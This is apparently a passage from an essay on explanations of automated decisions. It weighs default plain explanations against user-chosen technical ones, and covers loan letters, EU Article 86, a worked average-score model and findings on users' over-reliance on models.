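When explanations are optional, the people who would gain most may never open them, like some of the students in the tutoring experiments. Others think they already understand. Someone who has confidently misread a chart sees no reason to click on "How do I read this?", and the applicant in the loan example wouldn't ask about a missed payment because they never missed one. The right in Article 86 has the same weakness if organisations wait for a request, since people must first know about the right and suspect that something is wrong.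 BEUC wants EU guidelines to make organisations explain significant decisions without being asked.

A good default would help those who never touch the controls, while the controls would correct some of the default's mistakes. The earlier example with equal numbers of novices and experts shows how the two might work together. Everyone starts with the plain version, which gives an average score of 72.5%. Experts who switch to the technical version gain 10 points and novices who switch lose 20. If a share *e* of the experts and a share *n* of the novices switch, the average becomes

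72.5 + 5*e* − 10*n*.

Choice therefore improves on the default as long as experts are more than twice as likely to switch as novices. If 60% of experts and 10% of novices switch, the average is 74.5%, which matches a system that classifies 80% of users correctly, without requiring a profile. People don't always choose what works for them, as the picture and driving experiments showed, so *n* could be higher than a designer expects. Showing the technical detail below the plain text, instead of in its place, should reduce the harm to novices who open it, because they will already have read the version that suits them.

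The default explanation should contain whatever readers need but wouldn't know to ask for. A loan letter should give the main reasons for the decision, including any that the applicant can't change. It should also list any recorded event that might be a mistake and explain how to appeal. The exact weights and curves can go behind a link, because readers who want them will probably look for them.

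Letting users choose their explanations doesn't prevent over-reliance, which rose in the Delft experiment even among people who chose every explanation they saw. Aishwarya also found that participants who were more inclined to trust automated systems in general were less likely to keep a correct answer when the model was wrong (a correlation of −0.25). They may also be the least likely to open a page headed "When this model makes mistakes". They would be more likely to see a short warning about the model's most common errors if it appeared beside the recommendation.
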